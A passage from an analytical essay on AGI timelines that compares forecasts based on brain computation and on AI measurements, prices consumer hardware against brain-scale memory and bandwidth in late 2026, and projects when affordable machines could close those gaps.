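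Some forecasters have since based their forecasts on measurements of AI rather than on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the computing needed for an automated programmer from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI already speeds up their research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for such a programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, forecasts a more demanding milestone. Cotra, who now works at the AI testing organisation METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts she had made that January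 already felt "much too conservative".

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought Cotra and Moravec had made the same mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows how much computing evolution needed, but evolution's methods were very different from an engineer's.

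Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is plainly useless. He expected them to use computation just as differently, and thought comparing their computation seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

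He also thought that such estimates would tend to be too high. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware needed for AGI should fall while the hardware available rises. A fast serial machine can also do the work of many slow parallel parts by time-multiplexing, but the reverse is not generally true. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that AGI could run on fewer operations per second than the brain uses. This is a good argument about what is possible, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will find such a program.

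Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's model was useful as a rough upper limit on how long AGI would take. He argued that if a crude, expensive method becomes affordable by 2050, someone will probably have succeeded by then with that method or a cheaper one. He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. The limit holds only if the crude method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at a level not far beyond GPT-3's.

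Language models have since improved far beyond that level, though not through size alone. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that recent models also gained a great deal by doing more computation on each question before answering, which Cotra's model did not include. The essay also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did. The history of her model supports his main point, because the most important correction was to the growth of knowledge, and the estimate of the brain hardly affected the date. But Cotra was right that progress would come largely from training on far more computing power, and that computing power would grow steadily enough to measure.

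### AGI for $25 an hour

Two years after Yudkowsky's essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made running costs central again. They were entering an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require deployment on a large scale. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

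| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
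| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The $25 step has the lowest probability, largely because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. At the Capella cluster's price of about $1 an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s, $25 an hour buys 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 4,000 to 40,000 times too little. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, so a system that needed as much computing as they estimated for the brain would still be too expensive. The probability is as high as 16% because they allowed for AGI needing far less computing than the brain. On Carlsmith's figure, the arithmetic already costs less than $25 an hour, but the memory for a brain-sized network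 costs more.

Even if the $25 step were certain, the combined probability would rise only to 2.5%. If the supply of chips and power were also certain, it would be 5.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believed they had accounted for how success at one step makes success at another more likely. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up hardware improvements. If it does, several of the steps will become easier at once.

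It is too early to judge Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043. Progress in 2026 is weaker evidence against the forecast than it first appears, because they expected "stunning advancements" and treated AI that outperforms people at a high price as a separate achievement, easier than the one they were forecasting.

### Parallelism through copies

The systems behind this progress use parallel hardware differently from a brain. GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier language networks usually read one token at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage together and predict what follows each of them, because the passage already contains the tokens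 it has to predict.

This suits a graphics processor because most of the work is dense matrix multiplication, so the chip can read each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. The layers still have to run in order, but GPT-3 has only 96 of them. An older network reading 2,000 tokens would need at least 2,000 steps in a row.

Writing an answer is more serial, because each new token depends on the previous one. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on one H100, which can read about 3.4 terabytes per second:

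3.4 terabytes per second / 70 gigabytes ≈ 49 readings of all the weights per second

A single copy can therefore write at most about 49 tokens a second, and most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. But if 50 copies work on different tasks, the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them, and together they can write about 2,400 tokens a second. The copies all share one set of weights, whereas each brain needs its own synapses. Each copy still needs some memory of its own for the text it is working on, which limits how many fit on the chip.

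AI companies can thus run thousands of copies of a model on hardware that could not hold one brain's synapses. By Amdahl's law, the copies speed up a project only if they can divide the work. They can work well on mathematics, because they can try different approaches separately and a computer can check the results.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents' combined working time was about 880,000 hours, or a century. The result does not show how much adding agents speeds up the work, because one agent might not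 have found the proof in a century and 20,000 agents might not have halved the time.

It also does not show how much the agents found without human ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Capability before cheapness

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

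Alexander took earlier METR results as evidence about the length of the training examples in Cotra's model. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. A model might learn to do a day's work largely from short examples, in which case long tasks would not require the enormous training runs in Cotra's long-horizon estimate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

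Spread over 24 hours, $2,400 is $100 an hour, the wage AI Impacts used as its threshold for affordable hardware. But one person may have many agents working at once, so this is not the price of a single artificial researcher. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's price of $25 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 96 hours of human work. If the agents do more than that in a day, they already meet that price for those tasks. The average spending does not measure how much work the agents do, and OpenAI's own costs may be well below list prices.

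These figures suggest that advanced abilities arrive first as an expensive service, before anyone can run them on a cheap machine. Even at $1 an hour per agent, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $880,000. Moravec chose his $1,000 threshold for a single artificial human. A company that trains one model can sell the work of millions of copies, so it can justify a far larger investment. The arrival of a $1,000 brain-scale computer is therefore a poor guide to when the first AGI will appear, although the price of hardware will affect how widely people use it.

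### Four ways hardware can set the date

Hardware can delay AGI even if nobody needs a cheap brain-scale machine. Cotra's model covers only the size of the largest training run. If the methods exist but need 10^32 FLOP of training, nobody can build AGI until someone can pay for that much computation, even if the finished model would be cheap to run.

Researchers also need hardware for experiments. Cotra expected AI that automates AI research to greatly speed up that research, but one reader of her two-year update replied that computing power already limits even many small experiments. If a thousand automated researchers share a cluster that can run ten experiments at a time, most of their ideas will have to wait. They could still help by choosing better experiments or writing more efficient programs, but having a hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times faster.

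Running costs still matter once a model is trained. A model that needs thousands of hours to solve a problem may have the necessary ability but cost more than a person. Running costs have become more important because recent models do extra computation before answering, and users can pay for more of it to get better answers.

Finally, the world may not have enough chips or electricity, whatever the price per operation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought making 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) for AGI would be easy, but making a billion by 2043 would be nearly impossible. Power stations and chip factories take years to build. A shortage would also make the other three limits worse, because a chip serving customers cannot also train a new model or run an experiment.

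### Hardware overhang

Hardware might instead be ready before the software, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang. Enough cheap computing capacity already exists for a much more capable AI, but nobody yet knows how to program one. Once someone works out how, the AI can spread as fast as people can install it on existing computers. If Byrnes is right that AGI could run on a gaming computer, the overhang is already very large.

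An overhang can also arise from training, because a training run needs much more computing than a running copy. In Cotra's model, a cluster that completed 3 × 10^34 FLOP in a year would perform about 10^27 FLOP/s. Each copy needs 10^16, so the same cluster could then run

10^27 / 10^16 = 100 billion copies

Better algorithms would reduce the training requirement, and with it the size of the cluster and the number of copies it could run. Memory and communication limits would reduce the number of copies further. But even if that number fell by a factor of 100,000, the company would have a million copies on the day training finished. In this case, scarce hardware would delay the first AGI, but the cluster used to train it would be large enough to make AGI common almost at once.

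How abruptly AGI would arrive depends on how software improves. AI companies already fill their clusters with their best models, and software becomes more efficient every year. If progress continues this way, each improvement uses up part of the spare capacity, and AGI emerges from a series of increasingly useful systems. A large, sudden overhang would require a discovery that makes existing hardware far more useful than expected.

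### The case for doubt

Some sceptics think such a discovery is still needed, because adding hardware to current systems will not lead to AGI. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this view. Under METR's headline measure, a model can fail half its tasks. If a job requires ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a failure, the model will finish it only about once in a thousand attempts. An agent can often check its work and try again in software and mathematics, but many other jobs offer no quick test of whether a decision was right.

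80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off. AI's abilities are uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Sceptics can also point out that a person can learn an unfamiliar game or trade from far fewer examples than a neural network normally needs. In 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that AI was closing this gap, but she thought by then that the first transformative systems might not need to close it. They could automate AI research using skills they had learned inefficiently, then help people invent better learning methods. A central disagreement is whether they can take that second step. A commenter on *Contra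 Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is thousands of times less efficient than training it to predict text, and that the resulting skills are less general than people had hoped.

Models now complete longer tasks, which makes it harder to argue that they can only repeat familiar patterns but does not prove that the same methods will produce a system that can learn any job. If the sceptics are right, more chips will bring better specialised tools but not AGI, and its date will depend on a new idea whose timing cannot be predicted from price trends. Hardware would keep accumulating in the meantime, so the discovery could have a larger and more sudden effect than it would today.

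## Late 2026: what a consumer can buy and what it can run

Byrnes had in mind a gaming computer from January 2023 with 24 gigabytes of memory on its graphics card. In late 2026 a consumer can buy a faster card, or a desktop computer with 21 times as much memory. A worldwide shortage of memory chips has made both expensive.

### Four machines compared with a brain

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 in January 2025. By 15 November 2026, the retailer Newegg was charging at least $6,599 for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The next model down, the RTX 5080, has a list price of $999, but *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reports that its actual price had doubled by late October. These prices don't include the rest of the computer.

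The other two machines are complete computers in which the main processor and the graphics processor share one large memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, has 128 gigabytes. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, gives its price as $6,995. Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes costs $22,299, according to Miller (2026), in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

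The brain column below again assumes 10^14 synapses, each with one byte and one event per second, and one operation per event.

| Measure | Brain | RTX 5090 | RTX 5080 | DGX Spark | Mac Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | – | $6,599 | $2,000 | $6,995 | $22,299 |
| Arithmetic, 32-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 100 | 105 | 56 | 31 | About 33 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 100,000 | 32 | 16 | 128 | 512 |
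| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 100 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 20 | 575 | 360 | 240 | Under 450 |
| Machines needed to hold 100 terabytes | – | 3,125 | 6,250 | 782 | 196 |
| Price of those machines | – | $20.6 million | $12.5 million | $5.5 million | $4.4 million |

The Mac Studio's arithmetic rate and power limit are estimates. The rate assumes that each of its 80 graphics cores has 128 arithmetic units running at about 1.6 billion cycles per second. The power limit is based on Apple's remark, reported in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026), that four of the machines can run from one wall outlet. A standard American outlet supplies at most 1,800 watts.

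One RTX 5090 does slightly more arithmetic than this crude model of the brain requires. Reaching Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would take ten of the cards, or about five if 16-bit numbers are precise enough. But the RTX 5090 has less than a three-thousandth of the memory needed to store one byte per synapse, and the RTX 5080 has half as much memory as the RTX 5090. The Mac Studio comes closest, but its memory is still about 200 times too small.

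A stack of 196 Mac Studios would hold 100 terabytes and exceed the brain's figures for arithmetic and bandwidth. Its price, spread over three years, comes to about $170 an hour before electricity, compared with about $1,100 an hour for enough H100s at the Capella cluster's price. Shared memory of the kind Apple uses is much cheaper per gigabyte than the memory on a data-centre chip.

The connections between the Macs would be far too slow, however. If 86 billion neurons fire once a second and each spike takes 5 bytes to send, as on SpiNNaker2, the spikes add up to

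86 billion × 5 bytes = 430 gigabytes per second

Random wiring would scatter a neuron's roughly 1,200 synapses over nearly all 196 machines, so each machine would have to receive nearly all of this traffic. A Thunderbolt 5 cable, the fastest connection between two Macs, carries about 10 gigabytes per second in each direction. Mostly local wiring would reduce the traffic, but the program would have to place neighbouring neurons on neighbouring machines, as Yamaura and colleagues did with the cerebellum.

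Storage drives can hold the synapses more cheaply. *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (Gruber, 2026) lists a $7,500 charge for adding 15 terabytes of storage to a Mac Studio. At that rate, 100 terabytes would cost about $50,000. But a fast drive reads only about 10 gigabytes per second, so seven 16-terabyte drives reading in parallel would take 24 minutes to read every synapse once, while the brain uses each synapse about once a second.

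### The $1,000 forecasts

Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast what a complete computer costing about $1,000 could do. The cheapest current Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 5050, costs $420 in the United States, which leaves $580 for the rest of the machine. The card performs about 13 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

**Moravec's forecast is close to being met on arithmetic speed.** He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS by 2030. That converts to about 30 trillion FLOP/s, a little over twice what the $1,000 computer can do. At its list price of $999, the RTX 5080 did 56 trillion operations per second, though that price doesn't include the rest of the computer. The card's price has since risen to $2,000, which cuts its performance to 28 trillion operations per second per $1,000, below Moravec's requirement.

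**Moravec's memory requirement is thousands of times what an affordable computer has.** He thought the machine would need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Apple's cheapest Mac mini costs $900 and has 16 gigabytes, which is 6,250 times too little. In 1992 Kurzweil expected a personal computer to match the brain's memory in 2019, and that forecast has failed by the same factor.

**Kurzweil's forecasts for speed were also too high.** He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020 or 2023. The $1,000 computer with the RTX 5050 is about 770 times slower. Nvidia advertises much higher speeds for 4-bit numbers, but half of the operations it counts are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even by that generous count, $1,000 worth of RTX 5080 reaches only about a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. The formula in his 2005 appendix gives roughly 2 × 10^17 for late 2026, 15,000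 times the speed of the $1,000 computer.

Neither of them forecast memory bandwidth. The RTX 5050 can read 0.32 terabytes per second from memory, about 1/300 of what the crude brain model needs.

### How fast a home computer can run a language model

A chip running a single copy of a language model has to read the weights again for every token it writes, so the speed can't exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

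Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how this works. Anyone can download its 35 billion weights. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning its weights are divided into groups and a small part of the network determines which groups are used for each token. Only about 3 billion weights are active for each token, as the "A3B" in the name indicates.

Home users usually compress weights to about 4 bits, or half a byte, which costs a little accuracy. The whole model then takes 17.5 gigabytes, and each token requires reading 1.5 gigabytes. The upper limits are:

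RTX 5090: 1,792 / 1.5 ≈ 1,200 tokens per second

Mac Studio: 1,200 / 1.5 = 800 tokens per second

DGX Spark: 273 / 1.5 ≈ 180 tokens per second

If the model used all its weights for every token, the limits would fall to about 100, 70 and 16. Actual speeds are lower because the chip also reads its stored data about the conversation so far and loses time between layers, but ranking the machines by their limits is a good guide to which is faster. The DGX Spark and the Mac Studio do similar amounts of 32-bit arithmetic, but the Mac has more than four times the bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found the Mac faster for running models locally.

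The limit applies only if the model fits in memory. The compressed Qwen model is slightly too large for the RTX 5080's 16 gigabytes. A basic M4 Mac mini also has 16 gigabytes, and Tsai quotes the journalist Federico Viticci, who reports about 17 tokens per second for the same model on that machine. The Mac's bandwidth of 120 gigabytes per second would allow 80 tokens per second, but it is presumably slower mainly because it has to keep fetching weights from its storage drive.

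Viticci also ran a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at an average of 35 tokens per second on a Mac Studio with the older M3 Ultra chip. Assuming the M5 Ultra would be four times as fast, he estimated that it could exceed 120. But its memory bandwidth is only 50% higher, according to *Apple zeigt neuen Super-Chip «M5 Ultra»* (Rechsteiner, 2026). If bandwidth limited the older machine's speed, the new one would reach about 52 tokens per second. It could do better only if something else, such as arithmetic or inefficient software, was also slowing the M3 Ultra.

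Faster arithmetic speeds up reading a long prompt, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together, as it does in training. A machine with fast arithmetic and slow memory, such as the DGX Spark, is therefore better suited to reading a long document than to writing one.

### Why data centres get more from a chip

At 1,200 tokens per second, the Qwen model would use only a small part of the RTX 5090's arithmetic. Each active weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

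3 billion × 2 × 1,200 = 7.2 trillion operations per second

That is about 7% of the card's 32-bit speed. A data centre uses the rest by applying each read of the weights to many users' requests.

A mixture of experts needs especially many users, because different tokens use different groups of weights. The Qwen model would use each weight an average of about once per reading with 12 users and about 100 times with 1,200. Unlike a household, a popular service can easily gather that many requests.

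A home computer is also idle for most of the day. Over three years, an RTX 5090 bought for $6,599 costs 25 cents an hour if it runs all the time, but $6 an hour if its owner uses it for one hour a day. A data centre can assign idle hours to other users. A home owner can recover some of the difference by running many AI agents at once. With the compressed Qwen model loaded, the card has 14.5 gigabytes of memory left for the text that all the agents are working on.

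Because of these economies of scale, a person can pay to use a large model long before it is worth buying a machine that runs it well.

### How far home models trail the frontier

At 4 bits per weight, an RTX 5080 can hold at most 32 billion weights, an RTX 5090 64 billion, a DGX Spark 256 billion and the largest Mac Studio about a trillion. The practical limits are somewhat lower, because the text being processed also needs memory. A trillion is only a hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain.

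Open-weight models of this size have followed the best commercial models closely. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the performance of the world's leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That October, it put the average lag for open-weight models of any size at about three months. Many of the larger ones need more memory than a gaming card has, so some of the difference between the two lags comes from having to fit a model into 32 gigabytes.

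The estimate is based on standard benchmarks. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models may be more likely to optimise them for such tests. The lag in everyday use could therefore be longer.

A lag of 6 to 12 months also matters more when models are improving quickly. Suppose home models still trail by 6 to 12 months, and do so on METR's long tasks as well as on benchmarks. With public models at 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, home models can then manage tasks of only about 3 to 9 hours:

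27 / 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 2.7 hours

27 / 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 8.5 hours

These figures are more likely too high than too low, because small models probably do worse on long tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Even so, a consumer who can afford the hardware may now be able to run a better model than any company offered in March 2025, when the leading models had a time horizon of about one hour. Such a model would need only a tiny fraction of the brain's memory.

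When Epoch AI made its estimate, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. The card now costs more than two and a half times as much, though the lag may have stayed the same.

### The 2026 memory shortage

Some graphics cards became slightly cheaper in the first half of 2026. Prices then rose 15% in one month over the summer, as TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) reports. By early November they had risen 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

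TechSpot checks the lowest in-stock price for each model in each of ten countries, so many buyers pay more than the prices it reports. Price increases vary a good deal by country. In the United States, the RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in a month, reaching 68% above its list price, while the average across the ten countries was 41% above list.

The largest cards have risen the most in price. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) recorded that price at the start of September, up from about $4,900 shortly before. In November TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that neither manufacturer had a desktop with the card ready to buy, and that one RTX 5090 was on sale at Amazon for $7,679.80. A week later Newegg listed 21 versions, but the cheapest cost more than three times the launch price.

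The main cause is demand for memory from AI data centres. Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, attributes the shortage largely to Nvidia, which needs more and more high-bandwidth memory for its most powerful chips. This memory consists of stacks of chips placed beside the processor. The companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in computers and graphics cards, and factory space used for one is not available for the other.

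Nvidia's own desktop computer, the DGX Spark, has become more expensive as a result. It launched at $3,999, and buyers could still find it near that price in September, although Nvidia's recommended price had risen to $4,699. In October the 128-gigabyte machine went up to $6,995. Nvidia also introduced a 64-gigabyte version, which Dell sells for $4,999, $1,000 more than the 128-gigabyte machine cost at launch.

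Owners of the smaller version can connect several together to run larger models. It keeps the original's network port, which carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. The DGX Spark reads its own memory about ten times as fast, so splitting a model between two machines works best when they rarely need to exchange data.

Apple charges $25 per gigabyte for extra memory on every Mac mini and Mac Studio, up to 256 gigabytes, according to Gruber's list. When the 512-gigabyte option appeared in October, upgrading from 256 to 512 gigabytes cost $11,500, or about $45 per gigabyte. Even at $25 per gigabyte, 100 terabytes of memory would cost $2.5 million, not including the computers.

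In its November article, TechSpot warned that "the worst may be yet to come". Memory manufacturers can't increase production quickly because a new factory takes years to build, so prices in 2027 will depend largely on how much memory AI companies keep buying. TechSpot also considers whether Nvidia will release an RTX 5080 with 24 gigabytes in 2027. That card could hold the compressed Qwen model, but 100 terabytes would still take more than 4,000 of them.

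## 2027 to 2036: whether affordable machines could reach brain scale

Whether an affordable machine could reach brain scale by 2036 depends on how far today's hardware falls short and how quickly it gets cheaper. If the capacity that a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate, then

years needed = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The gap is the brain's capacity divided by the capacity a fixed budget buys now. Closing an eightfold gap takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At two years per doubling, that takes six years.

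### Four gaps and four trends

The table starts from the RTX 5090 at its November 2026 price of $6,599. That card already reaches the crude brain model's 10^14 operations per second, so the first row uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 instead. The other rows use the usual round figures for the brain.

| Measure | Gap | Doublings | Doubling time (years) | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
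| Arithmetic (10^15 FLOP/s) | 9.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 6 to 8 | 2032 to 2035 |
| Memory bandwidth (100 terabytes per second) | 56 | 5.8 | 2.6 to 3.6 | 15 to 21 | 2042 to 2048 |
| Memory capacity (100 terabytes) | 3,125 | 11.6 | 1.5 to 5.4 | 17 to 63 | 2044 to 2089 |
| Communication (10^14 TEPS) | 7,900 | 12.9 | 2.4 | 31 | 2057 |

Epoch AI finds that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on data-centre AI chips bought 49% more performance each year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. That record is short and the growth was uneven, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years. For graphics processors in general, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a longer doubling time of 2.5 years.

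Consumer GPU prices have recently risen. The RTX 5090 costs 3.3 times its launch price, which cancels about four years of progress at the slower rate.

The longer doubling time for bandwidth, 3.6 years, is Epoch AI's figure for a single graphics processor, so it applies only if the price of a card stays the same. The shorter one comes from ordinary memory modules. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the cost of bandwidth for DDR4, a common type of memory, fell by 55% between 2022 and 2025.

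**Memory capacity.** Both ends of the range come from AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*. DRAM is the main memory of computers and graphics cards. Its price per gigabyte fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, halving every 1.5 years. Since 2010 it has fallen by only 12% to 15% a year, depending on the dataset, which means halving every 4.3 to 5.4 years.

**Communication.** AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* estimated in 2015 that hardware for a billion TEPS cost about $11,000. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, the 8,192 H100s in NVIDIA's record run cost $213 million, or about $520 per billion TEPS. TEPS per dollar therefore rose 21-fold, doubling every 2.4 years. The hourly cost fell only 13-fold because AI Impacts spread the 2015 price over five years, while the 2025 price is spread over three.

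Across AI Impacts' full range for the brain's communication performance, 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, affordable machines would take between 25 and 37 years to match it. The prices behind this estimate come from supercomputers, but small machines offered no better value in 2015, when an iPad 3 delivered TEPS at the same hourly price as the Sequoia supercomputer.

### How the memory estimate changes

To put 100 terabytes in a machine that costs as much as today's 32-gigabyte card within ten years, memory per dollar would have to double every ten months:

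10 years / 11.6 doublings ≈ 0.86 years

Even the long-term average before the slowdown was only about half that fast. The answer changes a good deal if the machine needs less memory or the buyer has more money:

| Assumption | Doublings | Years at 1.5 per doubling | Years at 4.3 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per synapse, price of one card | 11.6 | 17 | 50 |
| Four bits per synapse | 10.6 | 16 | 45 |
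| One bit per synapse | 8.6 | 13 | 37 |
| One-tenth as many synapses | 8.3 | 12 | 35 |
| One bit per synapse and one-tenth as many synapses | 5.3 | 8 | 23 |
| Nine bytes per synapse, to record arbitrary wiring | 14.8 | 22 | 63 |
| A $1 million budget | 4.4 | 7 | 19 |

Halving the bits per synapse saves only one doubling. Some reduction is plausible, since Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that four bits is in line with existing estimates of the precision of the brain's operations. Cutting the number of synapses tenfold saves 3.3 doublings, as does increasing the budget tenfold.

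Ordinary memory is cheaper per gigabyte than memory on a graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) found 32 gigabytes of DDR5 memory for $379 in August, about $12 per gigabyte. At that price, 100 terabytes costs $1.2 million, so the memory alone would slightly exceed a $1 million budget. A year earlier, a 32-gigabyte kit was on sale for $90, and 100 terabytes would have cost $281,000.

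The modules would also have nearly enough bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module delivers 51 gigabytes per second, so the 1,563 modules needed to hold 100 terabytes could together deliver 80 terabytes per second. But a desktop processor usually has only two memory channels, so using all the modules at once would take a room full of processors and a network to connect them.

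### What is slowing the trends

The amount of memory that fits on a chip is growing more slowly than it used to. DRAM chips holding 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling that capacity to take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, has a similar problem. John Hennessy's Stanford slides describe its scaling as "falling behind logic", so each new generation of chips gains less memory capacity than arithmetic capacity. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

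Newer memory can also be harder to make. Between 2013 and 2026 the maximum capacity of a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from 4 to 64 gigabytes, and its bandwidth also grew 16-fold. But taller stacks and denser chips are difficult to manufacture and package, and Ma and Patterson found that the price of both capacity and bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Consumers cannot buy HBM separately because, according to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, its makers sell it only to accelerator companies, under confidential contracts.

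The immediate problem is competition from those companies. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although shipments grew only about 4%. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit (about $15 per gigabyte), compared with 20 to 30 cents in the past. Micron, one of the three largest makers, has closed its consumer memory business to concentrate on data centres.

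TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68% in 2027. It expects their total spending to rise by 50%:

1.5 × 0.68 / 0.47 ≈ 2.2

Their spending on memory would therefore more than double, while their other spending would fall slightly. Much of the increase would pay for higher prices, but consumers would still have to bid against buyers who were spending more.

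Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expects price rises to slow during 2027 and total 8% to 31% for the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*). The head of SK Hynix, another of the largest makers, expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030 (TechSpot, 2026). Memory makers benefit when buyers believe this, but they also know their own production plans. New Chinese capacity or a collapse in AI investment could end the shortage sooner.

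Ma and Patterson think the 2026 price surge is temporary and expect ordinary DRAM to start getting cheaper again. If they are right, the return to normal prices could by itself provide about two doublings.

### How much more efficient conventional chips can become

Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so cheaper chips are of little use to a household unless they also use less energy per operation. Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years.

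Ho and colleagues estimated where this progress must stop. They added up the least energy that a chip could spend on a 4-bit operation, which goes mainly on two things:

- **Switching transistors.** An operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 of them. To be reliable, each switch must use well above Landauer's limit.
- **Charging wires.** The energy depends on the wires' length and electrical properties and on the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues allowed voltages as low as 0.1, compared with about 0.7 today.

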